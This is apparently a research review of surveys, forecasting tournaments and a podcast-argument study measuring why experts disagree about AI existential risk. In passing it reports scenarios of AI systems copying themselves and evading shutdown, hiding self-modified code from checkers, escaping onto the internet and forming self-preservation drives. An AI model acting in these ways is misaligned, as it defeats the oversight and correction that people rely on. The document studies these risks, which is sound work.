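The corresponding correlation for the alignment problem was only −0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. This fits poorly with Field's explanation, because the alignment problem is the more basic idea and understanding it should matter at least as much as knowing a specialist term. Perhaps people claim to know "alignment" when they know little about it, which would make the result less clear. Or perhaps knowing the rarer terms is mainly a sign of spending time among safety researchers.

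Agreement that researchers should be concerned was almost unrelated to familiarity with any of the three safety terms Field compared it with (correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.09). So people who knew the literature were less likely to think the risks overstated, but hardly more likely to think their colleagues should worry.

The safety researchers may have produced much of the −0.23 by themselves. Suppose they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, and familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the others. Seven such people in a group of 86 would still produce a correlation of about −0.16, given how strongly they disagreed that the risks are overstated. Field reports the correlation only for the whole sample, so we can't tell how much of it would remain without the safety researchers.

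The answers about turning AIs off hold up better. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and four of them agreed that people could always turn off a bad AI. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is so low that none of the seven can have agreed. Even if all seven were among the 26, the four who agreed would be about 21% of the other 19, still well below 41%. But this comparison depends on four people's answers.

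Whatever the size of the link between knowledge and worry, worry could also lead to knowledge. People who are already uneasy about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and would learn the vocabulary by doing so. Informed sceptics may also have been less willing to take part, as Thomas Dietterich was with AI Impacts' survey. If people like him ignored Field's email, the replies would make knowledge and worry look more closely connected than they are.

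Another result shows the risk of inferring a cause from these figures. Respondents who knew Markov random fields were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about (correlation 0.28). Knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.14 with that opinion, too weak to rule out chance. A simple explanation for the first correlation is that safety researchers, who worried most, knew less about such technical methods. But Field's reasoning would let us conclude instead that people worry about AGI because they don't know enough machine learning.

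Gates's interviews had already suggested that knowing the vocabulary makes little difference to whether people accept the argument. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although far fewer knew the name of the argument for this view.

### Giving people something to read

The randomly assigned readings were a better test, because prior interest could not affect who read what. One group read a passage by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem. Another read part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and a third read an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The comparison group read a WIRED news story about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

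Respondents became very slightly more worried after reading the passages, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the groups hardly differed. Respondents liked Russell's passage best. Field suggests that people have firm worldviews and may get defensive when challenged. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the claim that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

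The experiment was too small and too brief to settle the question. With about 22 people per reading, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and each reading took less than five minutes, which is not enough time to learn a field's literature. Other researchers have tried to change experts' minds over weeks or months.

Some people who wrote comments on the readings had understood the argument and rejected it. Several objected to forecasting AI by extending a line on a graph. One pointed out that the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, far below the size of an atom. Another wrote, in answer to a different question, that intelligence and autonomy are separate things and that language models have no motives of their own. More reading might change these people's minds, but they already had reasons for their opinions.

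### Sceptics who know the literature

A sceptic can accept Field's correlation and still deny that it matters. People who know what a Saturn return is are more likely than most to believe in astrology, because believers are the ones who bother to learn the term. Climate scientists know their field's vocabulary and are more worried about warming than the average person, but they have excellent evidence for their concern. Familiarity and belief go together in both cases, so we can't tell from the correlation whether a field's claims are true.

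A reader of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* used a similar comparison to criticise a survey with a self-selected sample. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but this doesn't show that most philosophers do, since believers have more reason to choose that specialism. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies the point to AI, describing the safety community as an echo chamber where a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. It also argues that forecasters who study the question have no special knowledge to base their numbers on. If the community is an echo chamber, people who join it would pick up its terms and its estimates together.

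This is a good reason not to defer to specialists, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. A sceptic who has never read those arguments is badly placed to judge them, and Field's results suggest that many researchers are in that position.

But the survey tested knowledge of only one side's ideas. It did not ask whether respondents knew the main objections, and worried researchers might have done badly if it had. Sceptics have also written less about their views. According to *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), academic literature has seldom treated scepticism rigorously. The paper reconstructs three common sceptical arguments, one of which is that people would have chances to intervene before a catastrophe.

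Some prominent sceptics know the literature. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which Yann LeCun argued about instrumental convergence with Russell and others. In the version on Parlons Futur, another participant pressed LeCun to answer Russell, and LeCun named the "so-called" argument and summarised it himself. His case shows that a person can know the argument and remain sceptical, but not how common this is.

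### Workplaces

Where people work could affect both what they know and what they believe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. Such AI might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. All seven participants who worked at leading AI companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed such scenarios. New employees there could pick up the vocabulary from conversation, whether or not the arguments persuaded them.

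Academics described a different atmosphere. A PhD student said anyone raising these ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", which matches the first of Bensinger's reasons for silence. A company scientist, speaking as an outsider, thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge, so people who don't criticise seem uninformed.

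So some academics may keep their worries quiet, and others may never have examined the concerns. But many of the doubters gave technical reasons. They expected shortages of computing power or data to slow progress, or thought AI would struggle to distinguish important research ideas from mediocre ones. Field and colleagues had found 15 of the 25 participants through papers and workshops on related subjects, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain most of this scepticism.

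One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside had seen earlier objections of this kind turn out to be false. More sceptical participants answered that the companies depend on investors and have a motive to exaggerate. The sample can't show how common either opinion is, since only 25 of 182 people agreed to take part and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. The companies are also unusual, since respondents from industry as a whole were the most likely in Field's earlier survey to call catastrophic risks overstated.

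Participants at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. If people who are already convinced move to places where everyone knows the vocabulary, familiarity and belief will be correlated even if reading the literature has changed nobody's mind.

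## Experts and forecasters asked to persuade one another

Field's respondents spent less than five minutes on each text, so their answers could hardly show whether weeks of studying the arguments would change a sceptic's mind. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had specialists and superforecasters spend weeks or months explaining their views to one another. Both times, the two sides disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

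### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams. At the end, they read another team's reasoning.

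Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers instead tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' 3% is slightly below the 5% AI Impacts got from conference authors, but AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment and gave most respondents no deadline.

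Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and engineered diseases, though the difference was much larger for AI. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. So part of the disagreement about AI may come from a broader one about how fragile the world is.

### Why four months changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views. Participants who discussed the results online mostly blamed the format. One said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question. That person's team had a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken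 90 minutes. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so many superforecasters had few experts left to argue with.

Others thought the tournament had attracted the wrong experts. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so long on a website popular with people worried about AI that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

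One reader suggested that personality explained part of the gap. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments in their free time anyway, but an expert who agrees to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common subject, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody measured the participants' personalities, so this explanation is a guess, but the experts were clearly not typical of their professions.

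By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so neither group's record gave the other a reason to defer. Both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but one question about mathematics is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. The most and least worried participants had also agreed on most short-run questions, so the answers could do little to show which group was right.

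### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its second project to address these complaints. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

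The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took all power but left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views.

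By the end, the median estimate among concerned participants had dropped from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Final estimates varied enormously within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among concerned participants. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, which had little to do with the sceptics.

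These results count against Field's idea that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. The sceptics knew that alignment is a hard technical problem, that AI was advancing faster than people had predicted, and that companies have reasons to rush. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, wrote in the other side's voice that, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the sceptics had no convincing answer on instrumental convergence.

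But the sceptics still had low estimates after four months of the tournament, so they were unlikely to include people whom the arguments could easily persuade. Only two of the sceptics were experts, so the project also shows little about machine-learning researchers who reject the arguments. Some participants still felt misunderstood. Three of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

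Adversarial collaborations on any subject rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars describing their own experience said that beliefs had changed, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said that it was complicated.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best 33.

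A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to about 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%). If she thought such an AI had only a one in a thousand chance of appearing by 2030, she could expect to learn almost nothing from the question, even if seeing one would be alarming.

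The same arithmetic limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the outside world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%.

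Resolving even this crux would do little to bring Blake and Yael, a concerned participant, closer together. Blake put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at about 23%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4%. They thought the second result more likely, so on average they could expect their gap of about 23 points to shrink by about one point, mostly because Yael would be less worried after several uneventful years.

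For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. A sceptic called Gus wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me." Sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster would reach 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple conformity. Participants probably assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds, there was good new evidence. A warning from a well-known safety researcher may therefore strongly influence colleagues who are already worried but have no effect on a superforecaster.

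Participants also disagreed about whether it would be good or bad news if the world economy grew by more than 15%, several times the usual rate, in a single year before 2070. Ten thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some would take such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, while others would see it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

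All these conditional forecasts are unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants gave a median probability of 37% that an existential catastrophe would occur if AIs killed people in two separate and worsening incidents by 2030. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%.

Many of the arguments came from a disagreement about whether extinction or survival needs a long chain of events. Sceptics tended to say that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival requires many things to go right. Given five independent steps, each with an even chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five and about 97% if survival does. Participants couldn't settle by arithmetic which list of steps was right. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes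 slowly, and the concerned group on the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

### Disagreeing about when

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the next thousand years and about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table compares the groups' medians. Medians for separate periods may not add up to the median for the whole period.

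| Outcome and period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' 30% estimate as a sign that even they see a real chance of catastrophe. That is correct, but the 30% includes a miserable future in which everyone survives, so it is not their estimate of the chance of extinction.

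The agreement comes partly from the wider set of outcomes and partly from the longer period. Before 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe, but less than five times theirs for the wider set. In percentage points, though, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the wider set, and shrank to 10 only when the forecasts covered a thousand years.

A disagreement about timing can easily look like one about danger. Two researchers might both think there is a 30% chance of disaster once AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future, but one expects AI to do so in 2045 and the other in 2450, the two groups' median dates. If a reporter asks for the chance of an AI disaster by 2100, the first will say nearly 30% and the second almost zero. The reporter will probably describe them as an alarmist and a sceptic, although they agree about how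 dangerous such AI would be.

The sceptics and the concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The sceptics still gave a late date because they thought that the remaining tasks might matter a great deal, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to use such systems widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

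Timing can't explain all of the disagreement. Three of the eleven sceptics answered that AI would never displace humans in this way. The groups also disagreed strongly about what goals AI would have. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Many sceptics saw no reason why a machine's goals should require killing everyone. Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve very little trust, since most evidence that people can forecast well comes from events less than two years away.

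Several sceptics disliked being labelled unworried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Another argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### A standing panel of experts

The participants in these two projects made their forecasts in 2022 and 2023. The institute has collected newer opinions since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At launch, the people it counted as experts were 76 computer scientists (fewer than a quarter of the group), 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

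In the first three rounds of questions, the forecasts were much the same across the four professions. Only 8% of the comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This counts against the common belief that people in the industry expect much faster progress than economists do, though only 20 panelists worked at the five leading AI companies. Forecasts varied far more between individuals than between professions. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

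One early result had to be corrected. The institute had described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid version and 28% of the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post, argued that even the slow version assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The lack of a slower option might have drawn respondents towards faster forecasts. One of the panel's researchers replied that people who expected less could still pick "slow" as the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level.

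The post's other objection was harder to answer. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each version in 2030 as the best description of the progress made by then, not how likely each version was. Expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is likewise different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal made the same point, and in early December 2025 the institute changed its wording. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid version.

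Even if the scenarios made the experts more optimistic, the experts still underestimated AI's progress in programming. In the round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% predicted for 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

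The written explanations also showed that people can give similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Some panelists thought companies were building so many data centres because of a financial bubble, while others thought it was because AI agents would soon earn a great deal of money.

### Major risks, as the panel saw them in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, for disasters of very different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that before the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in the tournament, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster. Panelists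 most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The experts' estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The table shows their median estimates for such a catastrophe caused by AI.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
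| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert would attribute about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI in that scenario, compared with about 30% if progress were slow.

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these accidents to frighten governments into imposing strict rules long before a tenth of humanity could die. Panelists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI was becoming involved in every kind of disaster, so a future war or pandemic would almost certainly involve it. Others considered wars and pandemics large dangers even without AI.

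These estimates again show how much estimates of danger depend on expectations about timing. Two panelists could agree with every number in the table and still give very different overall estimates because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Figures like 0.08% are hard to interpret, because people are not used to expressing very small chances. The institute tested this in a survey of the public, which it published with the tournament results in 2023. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

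The second question differed from the first in the form of the answer and the list of rare events. Readers of the results disagreed about which difference mattered more. One thought people naturally connect percentages with ordinary uncertain events, such as elections, and "1 in X" with lotteries. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed repeating the test with common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

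The respondents were neither AI researchers nor superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. The employee's reasons also apply less well to AI Impacts' conference authors, many of whom had no settled opinion to limit the effect of the wording.

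### Asking the people who run the field

The answer can also depend on which experts are asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who were coming, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half answered between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Nobody answered below 5%, the median among conference authors.

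The question did not specify AI as the cause, so some of the 25% may reflect nuclear war or pandemics. Respondents disagreed about what "permanent disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought humans could lose power without the future being bad.

Selection could explain most of the difference between these respondents and conference authors without anyone exaggerating, since people who think the risk is tiny are rarely invited to such a summit. People who think AGI is far away are also less likely to enter the field, and the respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. AGI here means AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk (r = −0.25), so short timelines alone don't explain their worry.

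A critic of the survey also objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, circulated essays by leading members of the same circle, and then reported what the guests thought. The critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. One of the organisers accepted that the group leaned towards certain views, but replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. The essays are more likely to have affected answers about priorities than estimates of extinction risk. For example, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger stressed in several of the most popular essays.

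## How podcast guests argue about AI risk

Podcast guests explain their views at length and under their own names, whereas most participants in the forecasting projects gave their reasons anonymously, on questions the organisers chose. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse how guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast argued about AI. Fridman, a computer scientist, usually talks with a guest for two or three hours. The study was first posted in December 2025, and the revised version of September 2026 covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. It found that guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and less often about present facts or values.

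### Breaking a conversation into premises

The team first had models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. DeepSeek and Claude then each used the summary to identify, independently, the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two attempts and wrote the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, and most conclusions had four to seven premises.

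Every premise belongs to one of five kinds. The invented examples below could all support the conclusion that AI companies should slow down.

- *Present facts:* "AI already writes most of these companies' code."
- *Forecasts:* "Within five years it will do their research too."
- *Causes:* "Competition makes companies cut corners on testing."
- *Definitions:* "If nobody can switch a system off, it is out of control."
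- *Values:* "Losing control of AI would be far worse than getting its benefits late."

The models also added premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated, assuming the guest meant to be coherent. Of the conclusions, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated nearly all of their facts and forecasts, but left out about 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements. Koçak and colleagues suggest that guests took these for granted, perhaps wrongly.

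Two doctoral students checked the method on thirty of the summaries. They worked out the arguments themselves, then read the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 arguments. When they repeated the check on the June 2026 output, both fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments, and neither found anything invented.

That is reassuring, but the students checked the arguments against summaries that models had also written, so they could have missed an error in a summary. Where the models' conclusions differed from the students', one student attributed most of the differences to reasonable choices about how to divide up an argument. The students checked only this first stage, not the later one in which models decided where two guests disagreed.

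### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The team illustrates that later stage with Yann LeCun, who puts the risk close to 0%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it close to 100%. They appeared in separate episodes, so neither had to answer the other.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them. The first of the three dangers he addresses is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, will turn against its makers. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, which would give developers time to add guardrails. He also argues that people want to dominate because they belong to a social species, and that nobody has much reason to build that desire into a machine. He compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining them for decades without a general theory of safety.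 If some AI systems do go rogue, he says, people can use good ones against them.

LeCun said that a language model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon little more than a search engine does, and can't supply the practical skill. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks other systems' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. He argued that AI systems will keep improving, start to modify themselves and encounter people who mean harm. Keeping them safe would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store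 some of its code where nobody is checking. People can recover from an ordinary failure of computer security, but not from extinction. The models added a premise he left unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

The models found seven points of conflict between the two arguments. They classed three as "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any of the others:

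1. *A forecast.* Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace?
2. *A cause.* Could good AI systems contain rogue ones well enough for humanity to recover?
3. *A present fact.* In the past, people have found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that pattern apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

According to the models' analysis, the other four conflicts, such as whether a better AI system is easier or harder to control, would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the first, the pace of progress.

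Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men agree on values, since both consider extinction unacceptable, and disagree only on three questions that people could research. This conclusion seems too simple. AI could improve gradually and still learn to modify itself, so the first conflict is less clear than it looks. More importantly, LeCun says the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and both could be right. Airlines manage the risk of engine failure without guaranteeing that no engine will ever fail. Whether the two conclusions conflict depends on how small a chance of extinction people should accept, which is a question about values. The models' reconstructions of the two arguments don't include a direct answer to it.

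### Nine thousand comparisons

The models repeated this comparison for every pair of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, except pairs from the same speaker. The 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,182 such pairs, and the models classified 82% of them as incompatible. The figure was only 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, so optimists and pessimists on those subjects often made compatible claims.

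The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the conflicting arguments about existential risk, and how often it was at the root of a disagreement. The figures are averages across pairs.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
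| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests are more likely to disagree about causes and forecasts than about other kinds of premise. Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only about 39% of the premises. Guests disagree less about present facts than the number of such premises would suggest, probably because they use many of them as uncontroversial background, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion machines, which LeCun has no reason to deny.

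The result for values is less secure. When the team counted all disagreements and not just the roots, values made up 16.1%, almost the same as their share of the premises. The models had classed many disagreements about values as consequences of some other disagreement. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold whether they count all disagreements or only the roots, but their figures don't support this for values in the existential-risk debate. The finding that values are under-represented therefore depends on how well the models identified which disagreements would disappear if two people settled a different one, which a careful human reader would often find hard to judge.

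The models also sorted the arguments by the mechanism they relied on. Twelve guests made the most common pessimistic argument, which combines the alignment problem with instrumental convergence to predict that a superintelligent system would displace or destroy humanity. Ten made the most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. A guest could accept both, because the first is about what such a system would do and the second is about when anyone could build it.

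Eight guests argued that the real danger is people misusing AI. The study counts this as optimism about existential risk, no matter how worried the guests were about misuse. Four others described machines rebelling against their makers, as in the *Terminator* films.

Another problem is that the team paired every optimist with every pessimist, even though the episodes span eight years. If one guest saw no path to superintelligence in 2018 and another saw a clear one in 2025, the models could record a disagreement about forecasts, even if the first guest had since come to agree with the second. Some of the 25.7% may reflect how much AI changed between episodes.

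Using models to judge other models' work adds some uncertainty. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human readers. Two of the three models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a stake in the debate, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of the guests. Nothing in the study suggests that this affected the results, but having people check a few hundred of the disagreements would be more convincing than using another model.

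### One host and his guests

Fridman chose the guests, and many of them are not AI researchers. For example, the existential-risk pairs set the film director Alex Garland against the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The totals therefore describe how people argue on one popular show, and may not reflect how colleagues in a laboratory disagree.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that arguments that AI could cause human extinction make no testable predictions and so are not science. He also found them contradictory, because the system they describe is clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a badly written goal blindly. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, described how a misaligned system might find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved.

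The models classed the question of whether such arguments are testable as a disagreement about present facts. Koçak and colleagues recognise that it is partly a disagreement about what counts as evidence, which is not one of their five kinds of disagreement. New evidence might not settle it, because Andreessen and Yudkowsky would first have to agree on what sort of evidence matters.

Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments. Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones and 5.33 for neutral ones. After adjusting for topic, profession and a few other differences, the gap between pessimists and optimists shrinks to about a third of a premise. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more thoroughly. That would fit Bensinger's claim that worry about AGI sounds odd. But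 Fridman may also have pressed pessimists harder, which is hard to check because the models had removed his questions. Both sides used a similar mix of premises, so pessimists did not rely more on values.

Guests with technical jobs in industry were less likely than academics to draw pessimistic conclusions about AI. In private interviews, Gates had found no clear difference between academics and people in industry. Company employees may soften their views in public, which could explain the contrast. It could also arise because the two studies covered different people and questions, or because companies are happier for their optimists to appear on podcasts. Koçak and colleagues claim only to analyse the reasoning that guests expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions.

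### Are unstated values missing?

Guests often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they said could miss disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, the models added unstated values, so differences in those values could count as disagreements. Second, the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents had weeks to make their values explicit, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes.

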